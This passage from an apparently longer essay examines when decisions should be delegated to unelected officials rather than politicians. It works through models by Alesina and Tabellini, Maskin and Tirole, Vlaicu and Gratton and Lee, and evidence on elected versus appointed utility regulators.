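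Tucker also has rules for designing the agency. It should decide by committee, with one vote for each member, and no single politician should be able to fill the committee with allies. If the agency has several missions, each should have its own committee, most of whose members sit on no other, so that nobody neglects the less visible missions. The agency's goal should be specific enough that politicians can't change policy just by changing the people, which is nearly the opposite of Rogoff's device. When an emergency takes the agency beyond what legislators had in mind, it should consult key elected representatives, and only the legislature or the elected executive should extend its powers. In the two-task model, this corresponds to the politician stepping in when m has suddenly fallen.

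### Whether better results are enough

All of these arguments start from welfare, so someone could accept every number so far and still object that good results don't give officials the right to govern, just as talent doesn't give a neighbour the right to run your household. Tucker (2018), in slides for a talk about his book *Unelected Power*, adds a practical reason why legitimacy matters. When a government fails, citizens can vote it out and keep their faith in the system, but they can't vote out unelected officials, so those officials' failures may slowly erode trust in government itself.

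Tucker accepts the objection. He says that an agency that can't meet his principles has a legitimacy problem even if its results are good, and that politicians should keep its tasks. For agencies that can meet them, he applies what he calls a robustness test, which checks delegation against values that citizens already hold, such as democracy, the rule of law and the separation of powers. He adds a requirement to the design for each objection. According to Van 't Klooster's review of *Unelected Power*, Tucker surveys conservatism, liberalism, republicanism and a moderate social democracy, and finds that each gives its followers reasons to accept agencies that meet the principles.

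The review counts between 17 and more than 40 conditions for delegation, and finds it implausible that delegation becomes impermissible whenever one of them fails. It also doubts that central banks can avoid big distributional choices. When the Bank of England bought bonds to support the economy after the financial crisis (quantitative easing), the poorest tenth of households gained an estimated £3,000 each and the richest tenth about £350,000. A more precise mandate might settle some of these choices in advance, but legislators would have to update it so often that the bank would lose its independence.

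Van 't Klooster's later chapter therefore drops the claim that officials make only technical choices. It argues that officials will always make some political decisions, because legislatures have limited time and can't foresee every problem. How much freedom to give officials is a question for democratic politics. This answers the objection better than denying that such choices exist, but it works only if the legislature can change its mind. Tucker notes that the British Parliament can legislate easily, while American laws are hard to pass and then hard to repeal. This makes delegation in Britain easier to defend as something the public still chooses, but also less credible as a promise.

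### Where the case for central bank independence weakens

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, also attacked the economic argument. He told Tucker in 2017 that the problem was then too little inflation, so the argument from broken promises had lost its force, and that monetary policy was moving closer to matters that elected politicians normally decide. Tucker answered that politicians would have struggled to give the economy the support it needed after 2008, because low interest rates were unpopular with savers, who tend to vote. He added that people would not have trusted politicians to avoid inflating away the public debt. Summers's premise of too little inflation no longer describes Britain, where the Bank was raising interest rates in November 2026, but his point that monetary policy was moving closer to politics still stands.

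Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, argued at Columbia University in April 2026 that independence is less secure for financial stability than for monetary policy (Bailey 2026, *Central bank independence*). Central banks usually do both jobs, and the argument from broken promises applies to both, since a government that wants a stable financial system may still be tempted to relax the rules to encourage lending and growth. But success in financial stability, as Bailey put it, "comes when nothing happens", and legislators cannot capture it in a single number as they can the aim of monetary policy.

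Bailey gave other reasons as well. Interest rates affect everybody, whereas financial regulators use many separate tools, each of which affects particular firms, so the firms lobby harder. The pressure is greatest when regulators deal with individual banks. It also grows as the last crisis gets further away, which is when regulators should be building up defences. With financial rules, it is also clearer who gains and who loses, more government departments feel entitled to a say, and changing the rules often requires changing the law.

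Twenty years without a financial crisis are only weak evidence that a regulator is careful. Suppose the legislature will tolerate one crisis every fifty years, a careful regulator keeps to that rate, and a careless one would allow a crisis every twenty-five years. The careful regulator has a 67 per cent chance of getting through twenty years without a crisis, and the careless one has a 44 per cent chance. An observer who at first thought the two equally likely would, after twenty years without a crisis, be only 60 per cent sure that the regulator was careful. In Alesina and Tabellini's terms, the official gains little by doing the job well.

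Bailey proposed putting both jobs under a single goal, the value of money. Monetary policy would protect what a pound can buy, and financial stability policy would ensure that a pound in one bank is worth the same as a pound in another. He left open whether this covers enough, since much lending now happens outside banks. The proposal might make the Bank's work easier to explain, but it would not make the failures that regulators prevent any easier to see. Later, in September, Bailey (2026) argued in *The institutional form of independent central banks* that the authority of central banks rests on more than technical expertise and that they must remain accountable.

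Tucker proposes changing what the mandate measures. Politicians would decide, after weighing any long-run costs, how severe a shock the financial system must be able to withstand while still providing its core services. Outsiders could then check every year whether banks met that standard, without waiting for a crisis. They would still have to trust the tests, and Tucker notes in his slides that supervisors have insisted on keeping the condition of individual banks secret.

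## Dividing gains and losses between groups

Tucker wants legislatures to keep big choices about distribution for themselves. In the final version of their paper, Alesina and Tabellini call it "ambiguous" whether politicians or appointed officials should divide money between groups, and voters who don't yet know whether they will gain or lose may well do better with the official. People often summarise the paper as having shown that politicians should make these decisions, as Tucker wants, but that summary fits an early draft from June 2003, which listed purely redistributive policies among the tasks for politicians.

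### Sharing a cake between three voters

Suppose an office-holder raises some money, which Alesina and Tabellini call a cake, and divides it between three voters. The size of the cake is the office-holder's ability plus effort, with no luck in this version of the model. A career-minded official wants a big cake because outsiders judge her talent by its size, not by how she divides it. With the same cost of effort as before, her effort is 1. A politician needs only two of the three votes, so he gives half of the cake to each of two voters and nothing to the third.

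The politician's two voters expect to keep getting half the cake each if they re-elect him. They don't know whom a challenger would favour, so each expects only a third of an average cake from a challenger. The politician therefore wins if half of his cake is at least as big as a third of an average one, which means his cake must be at least two thirds of the average size.

Let ability have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With nothing to divide, the politician would make an effort of about 0.40 and win half the time. When he also cuts the cake, his effort equals the height of the bell curve of ability at the point

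(2 × average ability − effort) / 3

which works out at 0.36. He now loses only if his ability is more than 0.45 below average, so his chance of re-election rises to 67 per cent. He works less for the same reason that he wins more often. With that much room to spare he is less likely to find himself just short of the threshold, where extra effort would save him.

The fall from 0.40 to 0.36 is small, but the effect grows with average ability, the model's term for the part of the cake that an average office-holder would produce without trying. The table applies the same formula to larger values of average ability.

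| Average ability | Politician's effort | Politician's chance of re-election | What each favoured voter gets from the politician | What each voter gets from an official who divides equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 67% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 86% | 1.61 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.002 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 3.67 |

All of this depends on voters knowing more about the incumbent's favourites than about the challenger's. If the two favoured voters were certain that a challenger would favour them too, the politician would return to an effort of 0.40 and even odds. Alesina and Tabellini think the imbalance is realistic. If politicians care even slightly about particular groups, voters can learn which groups those are from their record in office, and a challenger has no such record. A politician with no convictions therefore has a reason to pretend to have some. They write that an ideology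 works like a brand name, because it lets voters know what to expect.

### What voters should choose in advance

When voters write the constitution, they don't know who will be in the politician's majority. If they don't mind risk, they care only about the average size of the cake, which in the first row is 2 with the official and 1.36 with the politician. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that such voters always strictly prefer an official who divides fairly. This holds if, as they assume, winning office is worth the same as being thought one unit more able. The politician would match the official's effort if office were worth about 3.1 times as much, compared with 2.5 times on a task with nothing to divide, so the power to redistribute strengthens the case for the official.

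Voters who dislike risk also care about how the office-holder divides the cake. Suppose they value a share at its square root and each cake is its average size. Each voter's expected utility is then 0.82 under an official who divides the cake equally, 0.55 under the politician, and 0.47 under an official who gives it all to one voter picked at random. The politician is a safer choice than the second official because he always includes two of the three voters.

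But this happens only if the official divides the cake very unevenly. If she chose at random among all the possible ways of cutting it, she would be worth 0.75, while the politician would be worth only 0.67 even if he baked a cake as big as hers. Alesina and Tabellini's argument for the politician holds only if the official has no fixed rule and also favours one group.

So much depends on whether a mandate can specify a fair division. Alesina and Tabellini changed their minds about this. In their 2005 draft, they thought the arbitrary official "more plausible" because the world is too complex for precise instructions about who should get what. The published paper repeats the worry but adds that the few officials who do redistribute seem to do it well, citing an Indian commission that shares revenue between states. A mandate can easily specify equal thirds or a formula based on population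 or poverty, but a rule for who deserves a disability pension would be much harder to write.

Another objection in the 2003 draft is that the delegation might not last. Once voters know whom the politician would favour, the favoured voters have a reason to take the task away from the official. In the first row of the table, these two voters would gain only 0.01 each, while the third would lose 0.67 and the cake would shrink by a third, but the two would still be a majority. In the last row each of them would gain 1.33, so the temptation is strongest where most of the cake comes without effort. A promise to leave the division to a fair official is like a promise of low inflation, in that a majority will later want to break it. This is a good reason to expect such delegation to be rare, and politicians have their own reasons for refusing it, but it does not make the politician the better choice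 in advance.

### When someone has to pay the losers

Alesina and Tabellini have a separate argument that does favour politicians. In the abstract of their 2008 paper, they prefer politicians where policies affect one another or where compensating losers is important. The 2005 draft sets out the model.

Suppose farmers want irrigation and an equally large group of commuters wants a road, but each unit of effort on the road also takes half a unit away from the farmers. When society writes the constitution, nobody knows which project will do the damage, and nobody can draft a mandate that covers every possibility. Society therefore tells the official to maximise the two groups' total benefit. She makes the efficient choice, an effort of 1 on irrigation and 0.5 on the road. The farmers end up with 0.75 (1 minus the 0.25 that the road takes away) and the commuters with 0.5. Both groups also get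 whatever her ability adds. The commuters come off worse because she held their project back for the farmers' sake and didn't compensate them, since moving money between the groups doesn't change the total.

The politician needs both groups to vote for him, so he moves money from the farmers to the commuters until both can expect the same. Like the official, he puts twice as much effort into irrigation as into the road. But he makes much less effort overall, because pleasing the farmers doesn't help him if the commuters vote against him. If each group has an even chance of being content, his incentive is half what it would be with a single task. With a standard deviation of ability of 1, he makes an effort of 0.20 on irrigation and 0.10 on the road, and each group gets about 0.12.

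With these numbers everyone does better under the official, even the commuters she neglects. But if office were worth five times as much to the politician, his efforts would match hers and each group would get about 0.62, which voters who dislike risk would prefer to an even chance of 0.75 or 0.5 under the official. The choice is therefore a trade-off between the official's effort and the politician's compensation of the losing group, and which matters more depends on numbers that the theory doesn't specify.

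Alesina and Tabellini give the example of a badly needed highway. The people whose land it would cross might be able to block it, but a politician can win them over with a package of compensation. An official might build a better highway, but she has neither the authority nor the motive to strike such a deal. In their 2004 draft, Alesina and Tabellini add that writing cheques takes no technical skill, so it would not impress the people whose opinion she cares about. They also point out that the politician compensates losers in full only because the taxes that fund transfers do no harm in the model. If they did some harm, he would compensate losers less than fully.

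The argument is weaker where a law can specify in advance who will lose and what they are owed, as compulsory purchase laws do for landowners, because an official can apply such a law. It is also weaker where the politician can win without the losers. In Alesina and Tabellini's cake model, he can win without the third voter, who gets nothing. This suggests that it matters whether he needs both groups, although they say that nothing of substance depends on it. A politician will probably compensate landowners who can delay a highway or swing a seat, but he has much less reason to compensate tenants who can do neither.

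In the 2005 draft they conclude that taking the welfare state out of politics "seems risky" because it redistributes so widely. They would delegate narrower parts of fiscal policy, such as detailed tax provisions and decisions about whether to tax now or later. Alan Blinder's proposal for an independent agency seems to them to make sense for these parts.

### Small groups with money

Sometimes a small, well-organised group gains at everyone else's expense. In Alesina and Tabellini's lobbying model, an office-holder divides effort between a task that serves the public and one that serves a small group, such as the owners of an electricity company. The owners have too few votes to influence an election, but they can illegally bribe a politician or an unaccountable official, or legally give money to a politician's campaign.

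Fines can deter bribes. Suppose each unit of effort an official spends for the owners is worth 2 to them, and each unit she spends on the public's task adds 1 to her reputation. With the usual cost of effort, a bribe is worthwhile unless the expected fine is above 1.5. If the authorities catch one bribe in ten, the fine must be above 15. If each unit were worth only 1.5 to the owners, an expected fine of about 0.63 would deter the bribe.

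Owners can influence a politician through campaign contributions, without bribery. The contributions make voters easier to please, so the politician can do less for them and more for the owners. At a value of 2 per unit, the owners will contribute if the first pound lowers the standard that voters set by more than half a pound's worth. Alesina and Tabellini therefore prefer officials to politicians for regulating utilities in countries with strong courts. Where bribery goes unpunished, they see little reason to prefer either.

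A footnote in the paper mentions that a company may offer its regulator a well-paid job later. This is a serious problem for the paper's model, in which the official makes an effort because she wants to impress future employers. If those employers are the firms she regulates, she may want to show them something other than skill at protecting consumers.

### Minorities who may be badly hurt

When an office-holder divides a fixed total among voters, one voter can gain only if another loses. Maskin and Tirole instead studied decisions in which a minority may lose far more than the majority gains. They quote James Madison's warning about majorities united by a common interest and Alexander Hamilton's argument that judges need permanent tenure to stand up to elected legislators.

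Suppose most of a country wants a dam and the people upstream don't. Each group knows what suits it, but voters don't know how much damage the dam would do. With probability h (x in the paper), the damage is slight and building adds B to total welfare, so the majority should prevail. Otherwise the damage is severe and building subtracts L. Not building leaves total welfare unchanged. Some officials always side with the majority, some always side with the minority, and the rest are impartial and build only when doing so raises total welfare.

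Let B be 1 and L be 2, and suppose that 40 per cent of officials side with the majority, 20 per cent with the minority, and 40 per cent are impartial. In a referendum the majority always wins, so each decision scores

hB − (1 − h)L

on average. An unaccountable official scores the same if she sides with the majority, 0 if she sides with the minority, and hB if she is impartial. A politician with a weak office motive follows his own views too, but the majority re-elects him only if he builds. The table gives the total for two separate decisions, with an election in between.

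| Probability that the majority should prevail (h) | Referendum | Unaccountable official | Politician, weak office motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.86 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.70 | 1.44 | 1.58 |

The unaccountable official is best when h is below about 0.67, the politician between there and 0.90, and the referendum above that. The politician's rank changes with h because the election always removes officials who side with the minority, but also removes impartial officials who refused to build. When h is 0.5, two thirds of re-elected politicians side with the majority, compared with 40 per cent of newcomers, and the second decision is worse than it would have been without an election. When h is 0.86, most impartial politicians build and are re-elected. They make up 46 per cent of those re-elected, and none of the others side with the minority.

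A politician with a strong office motive is never the best choice. Even if he is impartial and knows the dam would destroy people's homes, he builds it to keep his job. The unaccountable official is then the best choice when h is below about 0.86, and the referendum is best above that.

The size of the possible harm matters as much as its probability. If h stays at 0.86 and L rises from 2 to 10, the unaccountable official does slightly better than the politician with a weak office motive, even though the majority should still prevail six times out of seven. The official overtakes the politician when L is about 9.

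Secure tenure does not make officials impartial, though. If 80 per cent of officials sided with the majority and only 10 per cent were impartial, the unaccountable official's total at an h of 0.5 would fall from 0 to −0.7. A flat ban on dams scores 0 whoever is in office. With the original mix of officials, a ban does as well as the unaccountable official when h is 0.5 and better when it is lower. Maskin and Tirole don't consider a ban, but some constitutional rights closely resemble one. The case for a judge is strongest when the minority is often at risk but a ban would block too many good projects.

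They read the US Constitution as a way of sorting decisions by h. In a case that touches a constitutional guarantee, a minority is probably at risk, so the case goes to federal judges with life tenure. Other decisions stay with elected representatives.

Judges may also change how elected leaders behave. Fox and Stephenson (2015), in *The Welfare Effects of Minority-Protective Judicial Review*, point out that courts can make it easier for leaders who favour the minority to pass for leaders who favour the majority. Suppose harm to the minority is measured from 0 to 10. Without courts, leaders who favour the majority choose 10 and leaders who favour the minority choose 0. If courts strike down anything above 4, leaders who favour the majority choose 4, and those who favour the minority can choose 4 too and look the same. If seven in ten leaders favour the minority and all of them do this, average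 harm rises from 3 to 4. The example is simplified, but it shows that judicial limits can make things worse for the people they are meant to protect, particularly where most leaders already favoured them.

### Why the answers differ

In all these models, a politician looks after the people whose votes he needs. He compensates the commuters for that reason, but he builds the dam because he can win without the people upstream. Whether voters should replace him with an appointee therefore depends partly on whether he needs the votes of the likely losers. Landowners who can hold up a highway may do better with a politician, while a permanent minority has more to fear from a politician than from an appointee.

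Whether to delegate decisions that divide gains and losses between groups also depends on what motivates the official. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, she doesn't care who gets what, so somebody has to write a fair division into her mandate and make sure she follows it. In Maskin and Tirole's model, she has her own views about who should prevail. Nobody has to define fairness for her, but the public bears the risk that she is biased. Sharing revenue between regions by a formula suits an official with a mandate. Few people could write a formula for when a majority may override a minority's objections, so that decision needs an official with good judgement and a secure job, and how society selects her matters a great deal.

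A legislature can also write down what it can agree is fair and delegate the rest. In their 2003 draft, Alesina and Tabellini suggested that elected representatives could decide how much the income tax should redistribute, and an independent body could then design the rates and exemptions. Legislators could no longer hide favours for lobbies in obscure clauses, although the lobbies might try to bribe the independent body instead.

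## Which tasks politicians choose to hand over

Politicians who want to win the next election decide which agencies to create, usually through ordinary laws that their successors can repeal. In the 2005 draft of *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, Alesina and Tabellini worked out which tasks such politicians would give away, and found that the answer has little to do with which tasks politicians ought to give away. Their 2008 paper again found that the tasks politicians would give away generally differ from the ones they should.

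### Why voters don't punish the wrong choice

In the 2005 model, the incumbent has one task he must keep and a second he may hand to an independent, career-minded official. Voters know who does what and judge him only on the tasks he kept. If voters don't mind risk, he wins half the time whatever he delegates, because they compare him with an average replacement.

Voters don't vote out a politician for keeping a task that an official would do better. They expect the challenger to make the same choice once in office, so replacing the incumbent wouldn't move the task to the official.

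He can then consider only his own convenience. Suppose ability on each task has a standard deviation of 1, effort has the usual cost, and winning is worth 1 to him. If he delegates the second task, he makes an effort of 0.40 on the first and the official makes an effort of 1 on hers. If he keeps both, his effort falls to 0.28 on each, because the election now depends on two uncertain abilities and extra work is less likely to decide it. Voters get a total effort of 1.40 if he delegates and 0.56 if he doesn't, but the total cost of his own effort is 0.08 either way, so he is indifferent. Any rent from the second task, meaning a private benefit such as jobs for friends, is enough to make him keep it.

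Whether a politician keeps both tasks also depends on how they are related. If they need similar skills, as in Alesina and Tabellini's example of foreign policy and foreign aid, someone talented at one tends to be talented at the other, which makes the election result even more random. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two abilities, the politician's burden from keeping both tasks falls to about 0.05, so he keeps them. If work on the first task also helps the second, voters come to expect more of him. When each unit of effort on the first adds half a unit to the second, his burden from keeping both rises to about 0.13, so he delegates the second and then ignores the help he could have given it.

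These results depend on forward-looking voters. Voters in Ferejohn's model punish past conduct on principle, so they could dismiss any politician who kept the wrong task. Alesina and Tabellini accept that this would give voters some control over who does what. The results also depend on voters knowing who does what, which is a generous assumption. The Georgians who blamed their government for the exchange rate did not know that the central bank controlled it.

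### Coalitions and campaign money

A politician always keeps the power to divide money between groups, because it raises his chance of re-election and lets him work less, as the cake-splitting example showed. Alesina and Tabellini think this is why governments delegate interest rates but not taxes. The problem of broken promises can't explain the difference, because it is at least as bad for taxes.

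The 2008 paper favours giving a policy to officials when a small group has a lot at stake in it. As with electricity regulation, this is because the law can deter bribes to an official but allows campaign contributions to a politician. Whether the politician agrees to hand over such a policy depends on how much he can collect in contributions.

If an import quota is worth £10 million to one industry and £8 million to another, a minister can get them to bid against each other and raise about £8 million for the next campaign. If only one industry wants the quota and can dictate terms, the minister gets almost nothing and may as well let an independent regulator decide. Alesina and Tabellini therefore expect politicians to keep control of trade policy, where industries compete for protection, and to delegate the regulation of single industries. Consumers, who are not represented in the bidding,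 would want an official to decide in both cases.

### Risky tasks and blame

The abstract of the 2005 paper gives blame as a reason for delegating risky policies, but the paper's argument holds only if voters dislike risk. Such voters favour an incumbent whose ability they know over a challenger whose ability they can only guess, and they can judge the incumbent's ability best when luck plays no part in his results.

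Suppose one skill serves both tasks, with a variance of 1, and luck adds a further variance of 1 to results on the risky task only. Voters with a standard degree of caution (a constant risk aversion of 1) value an unknown challenger half a point below a politician known to have average ability. An incumbent then wins about 69 per cent of the time if he keeps the safe task and about 64 per cent if he keeps the risky one. He also works harder on the safe task, with an effort of about 0.35 against 0.27, because its results show his ability more clearly. If office is worth 1 to him, the better chance of winning outweighs the extra effort, and he delegates the risky task. If office were worth more than about twice as much, the extra effort would outweigh the better chance of winning, and he would keep the risky task. He might also keep it if luck made it easier to hide large rents.

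The same trade-off applies to openness. Publishing clear accounts lets voters get to know a politician, which helps him against an unknown rival, but leaves him less room to take rents. Alesina and Tabellini think this explains why so many government budgets are hard to read.

The following table compares the politician's choices with those that voters would make in advance.

| Task | Voters choosing in advance | Politician in office |
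|---|---|---|
| Dividing money between groups | An official, if a mandate can define a fair division | Keeps it |
| Policies that rival lobbies compete over | An official, if courts punish bribery | Keeps them |
| Regulating an industry with one strong lobby | An official, if courts punish bribery | Is willing to hand it over |
| Tasks where luck hides skill | A politician, if luck matters enough | Tends to hand them over |
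| Promises that governments are tempted to break | An official | Hands them over if they are also risky or burdensome |

Shifting blame can help the public when a country needs an unpopular policy. European politicians often attack the European Commission for tying their hands, but in private some welcome the constraint and even suggest how the Commission should word its recommendations. The International Monetary Fund can serve the same purpose. Politicians get this protection only if the delegation is complete, because a minister who can overrule the agency has to explain why she didn't when its policy fails.

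### Plausible deniability

Politicians can shift blame more easily when voters can't tell whether a bad policy came from the politician's bad intentions. Fox and Jordan (2011), in *Delegation and accountability*, modelled legislators who can either set policy themselves or leave it to an expert official. In their model, delegation gives the legislator plausible deniability under some conditions, and voters can then be better off if the law restricts delegation.

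An invented example, again about the pesticide, shows how this could happen. Voters think a ban is 80 per cent likely to be right. Six in ten ministers want whatever is right, and the other four favour the manufacturer and never want a ban. No minister knows whether a ban is right. Expert agencies do, but half of them serve the manufacturer, and ministers know which ones.

If ministers must decide for themselves, they all impose the ban, because an honest minister with no better information would impose it and refusing would reveal that a minister favours the manufacturer. The decision is right 80 per cent of the time. If ministers may delegate, honest ones do so when the agency is honest and otherwise impose the ban themselves, while those who favour the manufacturer always delegate. When an agency then refuses the ban, there is still a one in five chance that the minister is honest, and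 a minister with a comfortable lead may survive that level of suspicion. Allowing delegation lowers the share of correct decisions to 78 per cent.

So delegation works as an excuse only if the expert knows more than the minister, since otherwise no honest minister would delegate, and only if the minister can see the expert's bias but voters can't. In this example, voters lose from delegation only if more than about 45 per cent of agencies are captured. With 30 per cent captured, the decision is right 87 per cent of the time, and banning delegation would be a mistake even though it would expose more bad ministers.

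Corruption works in a similar way. *Plausible deniability* models politicians who can engage in corruption directly or through agents, some of whom occasionally act on their own. In one equilibrium, voters rationally re-elect a politician after corruption that she can plausibly deny. In the model by Lodato and colleagues, voters see the final policy but not who proposed it, so even an honest official who corrects a bad politician's choice may get that politician re-elected.

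### How much freedom a legislature grants

Delegation is also a matter of degree. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran argued that Congress chooses between writing detailed laws and leaving the details to an agency much as a firm chooses between making a part and buying it. Congress picks whichever option is better for its members politically.

The usual model of this choice weighs the agency's knowledge against the difference between its aims and the legislators'. Suppose the right policy differs from the legislators' best guess by an unpredictable amount with a variance of 1, and their loss is the square of the error. If they write the details themselves, their expected loss is 1. If they delegate to an agency that knows the right policy but aims half a unit to one side of it, their loss is only 0.25. If the agency aims one and a half units to one side, their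 loss is 2.25, so they will write the rules themselves or allow the agency only small departures from them. The model therefore predicts that Congress will grant more freedom on complicated subjects and less when the other party controls the executive. Epstein and O'Halloran found both patterns in American laws passed since the Second World War.

Legislators weigh their own aims when they delegate, and these need not match the public's, even when they seem to be sensibly seeking expertise. The need for expertise also doesn't fully explain delegation. Stiglitz, in *Delegating for Trust*, asks why Congress doesn't invest in more expertise of its own if it needs it. One possible answer, which follows from Alesina and Tabellini's argument about risk, is that legislators with the expertise to decide would also have to answer for the results.

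### Officials whom politicians can dismiss

Politicians can remove most of the officials they appoint, so those officials are not independent. In 2004, councils appointed the chief executive in about 60 per cent of American cities with more than 25,000 residents. Politicians cannot easily shift blame to an official they can remove, but this arrangement can work well for voters. Vlaicu compared it with direct election of the executive, keeping everything else the same.

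An executive proposes a policy in each of two periods, and an elected legislature approves or blocks it. The right policy is worth 1 to voters, a wrong one is worth −1, and no change is worth 0. The legislature doesn't know which policy is right when it votes, but everyone learns the result of the first decision soon after the election. The legislature can then dismiss an executive it appointed, but not one elected by voters.

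Suppose the popular policy is right with probability 0.6, and each branch independently shares the voters' goals with probability 0.8. If an elected executive chooses the unpopular policy, the chance that she shares the voters' goals falls to 73 per cent, below a newcomer's 80 per cent. Voters still do better by keeping her, which is worth 0.53 to them in the second period, against 0.48 for replacing her. The legislature will soon learn whether she shares the voters' goals, and if she doesn't but the legislature does, it will block her. It would not know a newcomer's goals. Since voters re-elect her whatever she does, an elected executive with bad goals can pursue them without losing office.

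An appointed executive has more reason than an elected one to make the right decision. A congruent legislature will dismiss her if her first decision turns out wrong, and a non-congruent one will keep her either way. She therefore makes the right decision unless she would gain more from the wrong one than 80 per cent of the value of another term. As Vlaicu points out, this reverses Maskin and Tirole's account, because the elected executive behaves like their unaccountable judge and the appointed one is accountable to the legislature.

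In this example, an issue counts as complex in Vlaicu's sense when p is below about 0.65. Above that, voters dismiss elected executives who choose the unpopular policy, and pandering returns. Appointment still gives better results as long as p is no higher than s. If p is 0.9, an elected executive who panders is right 90 per cent of the time, while an appointed executive who doesn't want the job quite enough to behave is right only 80 per cent of the time, so direct election does better. If the appointed executive wants the job enough to behave, she is right every time and appointment does better.

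Appointment also needs less from voters when results can arrive before the election. Suppose the legislature always learns them in time and voters learn them with probability q. A legislature with bad goals would like to keep an executive who shares them, but voters who find out will throw it out. If another term is worth R times as much to the legislature as one policy of its choice, it will dismiss the bad executive when

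q ≥ 1 / (R + 1)

With R at 4, a 20 per cent chance that voters will find out is enough to make the legislature act as fully informed voters would. A directly elected executive would behave that well only if voters were certain to find out. But Vlaicu compares the best equilibrium under each system. In another equilibrium, the legislature keeps every executive before the election, good or bad.

### When a later government takes the task back

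In Alesina and Tabellini's model, each new government can change which tasks it delegates, but voters expect every government to make the same choice. Recent models of populism try to explain why governments choose differently. In ProMarket, Gabriele Gratton and Jacob Edenhofer describe delegation as insurance for a majority that may soon become a minority.

In their example, policy A gives 60 voters 11 points each and the other 40 nothing, while policy B gives all 100 voters 10 points each. A majority vote chooses A, for a total of 660, while technocrats who maximise total welfare choose B, for a total of 1,000. Letting technocrats decide leaves each member of the majority one point worse off today but insures them against losing power. If they expect to get nothing when the other side governs, delegating is worthwhile unless they are at least 91 per cent sure of staying in power. But the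 insurance works only if the next majority leaves the technocrats alone.

If majorities keep changing and technocrats don't consistently favour one group, each majority has the same reason to keep delegating as insurance against losing power, and the technocracy lasts. If one group expects to go on winning, it hardly delegates at all. Between these cases, Gratton and Edenhofer find cycles in which majorities who like what technocrats do, and fear losing power, delegate to them, and later majorities who dislike it take the decisions back. Gratton and Edenhofer think the United States is in such a cycle now. They also warn that stronger checks on government can backfire, because voters who trust the checks to hold may see less danger in electing a leader with authoritarian leanings.

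*Drain the Swamp* (Gratton and Lee, 2025) explains why populist leaders often replace experienced officials with novices, which a simple change of majority does not explain. In their model, officials and voters agree on what to do once the facts are known. But officials are quicker to take emergency measures, because their jobs are safer than voters' jobs if the economy suffers. Only experienced officials can detect a threat, and voters can't see whether they have. Voters can stop an emergency measure only by replacing the official with a novice, who will take time to learn the job.

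Competence matters because finding nothing is weaker evidence of safety when an official often misses threats. Suppose a threat is real 10 per cent of the time, and that voters want emergency measures if the chance is above 20 per cent and officials want them if it is above 5 per cent. An official who detects nine threats in ten and finds nothing puts the chance at about 1 per cent, so she agrees with voters that no measures are needed. An official who detects only four in ten and finds nothing puts it at about 6 per cent, so she wants measures that voters oppose. After finding nothing, officials disagree with voters if they detect fewer than about 53 per cent of threats.

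Whether an experienced official acts without a real warning depends on how hard she is to replace. If she is very good at delivering ordinary services, voters will not replace her, and she can do as she likes. Gratton and Lee call this a technocracy. If she is easier to replace and the disagreement is mild, she acts only on real warnings. When the disagreement is stronger, voters sometimes remove experienced officials. In "informed populism" they do so only after learning that an official acted without a warning. In "preemptive populism" they sometimes do so without knowing whether she did, and may dismiss officials who were serving them well.

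More transparency makes preemptive dismissals rarer but informed ones more frequent, because voters catch more officials, so reducing the two kinds requires opposite reforms. Protecting officials from dismissal can start the cycle in a country that had avoided it, since voters who can't discipline officials by ordinary means demand drastic ones. In a country already in the cycle, protection may make purges rarer, but only because officials constantly exceed their mandate and voters constantly try, and usually fail, to remove them. Recruiting officials whose interests are closer to the average voter's, or narrowing the gap in job security between public and private employment, is the only reform that never makes purges more frequent.

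In European survey data from 2017 to 2022, Gratton and Lee also found that distrust of public servants was the most reliable predictor of support for anti-elite populist parties. This is only a correlation, and populist leaders who attack officials may be creating the distrust.

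## Evidence from elected and appointed judges, regulators and city officials

Most tests of these models come from the United States, where some states and cities elect judges, utility regulators and treasurers while others appoint them. The case for appointing them requires that elected and appointed officials behave differently, that voters' opinions cause the difference, and that voters end up worse off as a result. Researchers have good evidence that the two groups behave differently and fairly good evidence that voters' opinions cause some of the difference. They have much less evidence of harm, because they can rarely tell what voters would have wanted if they had known what the official knew.

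### Why a simple comparison misleads

States and cities that elect an official may differ in other ways from those that appoint one. Suppose strong consumer groups cut a household's electricity bill by $100 a year, and that 80 per cent of the states that elect regulators have such groups, compared with 30 per cent of the states that appoint them. Average bills will then be $50 a year lower in the states with elections, even if the method of choosing regulators has no effect on bills.

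Comparisons of elected and appointed officials face a selection problem, because places that elect officials may differ in other ways from places that appoint them. Researchers can adjust for the differences they measure, but they cannot be sure they have measured the ones that matter. Better designs compare the same official at different points in her term, or compare places that narrowly chose to elect officials with places that narrowly chose to appoint them. Even a convincing comparison may not show how elections produce their effect, since they can change both who gets the job and what that person does in it.

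### Electricity prices

Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, started from the fact that each voter has only one vote for governor. When the governor appoints the electricity regulator, that vote has to cover electricity prices along with taxes, schools and everything else. Suppose 92 voters in 100 choose a governor based on taxes and schools, and split evenly. They would all like cheaper electricity, but none of them would switch candidates for it. The other eight work for the electricity company or own shares in it, and will vote for whoever promises a regulator friendly to the company. Both candidates therefore make that promise. If voters elect the regulator separately, electricity is the only issue in that election, and a candidate who promises low prices wins by 92 to 8.

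The appointed regulator in this model serves the governor's electoral interests, unlike Maskin and Tirole's judge. If elected regulators do better than she does, that is evidence against political appointees, but we can infer little from it about officials whom politicians cannot influence.

The prices fit the model. In a summary of the research, Besley reports that he and Coate compared 40 states that kept the same method of choosing regulators from 1960 to 1997. Households paid significantly less, by about $60 a year at 1992 prices, where voters elected the regulator. An earlier study by Smart, using 1985 data, found lower telephone rates in states that elected their utility commissioners.

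Besley and Coate adjusted for the year and for each state's costs, population and economy. But because none of the 40 states changed how it chose regulators, they could not compare prices in the same state before and after a switch. A lasting difference between states that their adjustments missed, such as the consumer groups above, would look like an effect of elections.

In *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies*, Guerriero (2006) tried to allow for this by modelling how states choose. With this correction, electing administrative law judges still seemed to matter, but electing regulators did not. Other estimates, for 49 states between 1970 and 1997, show lower prices under elected regulators with and without such a correction. Prices are therefore probably lower under elected regulators, but it is less clear that electing them is the cause.

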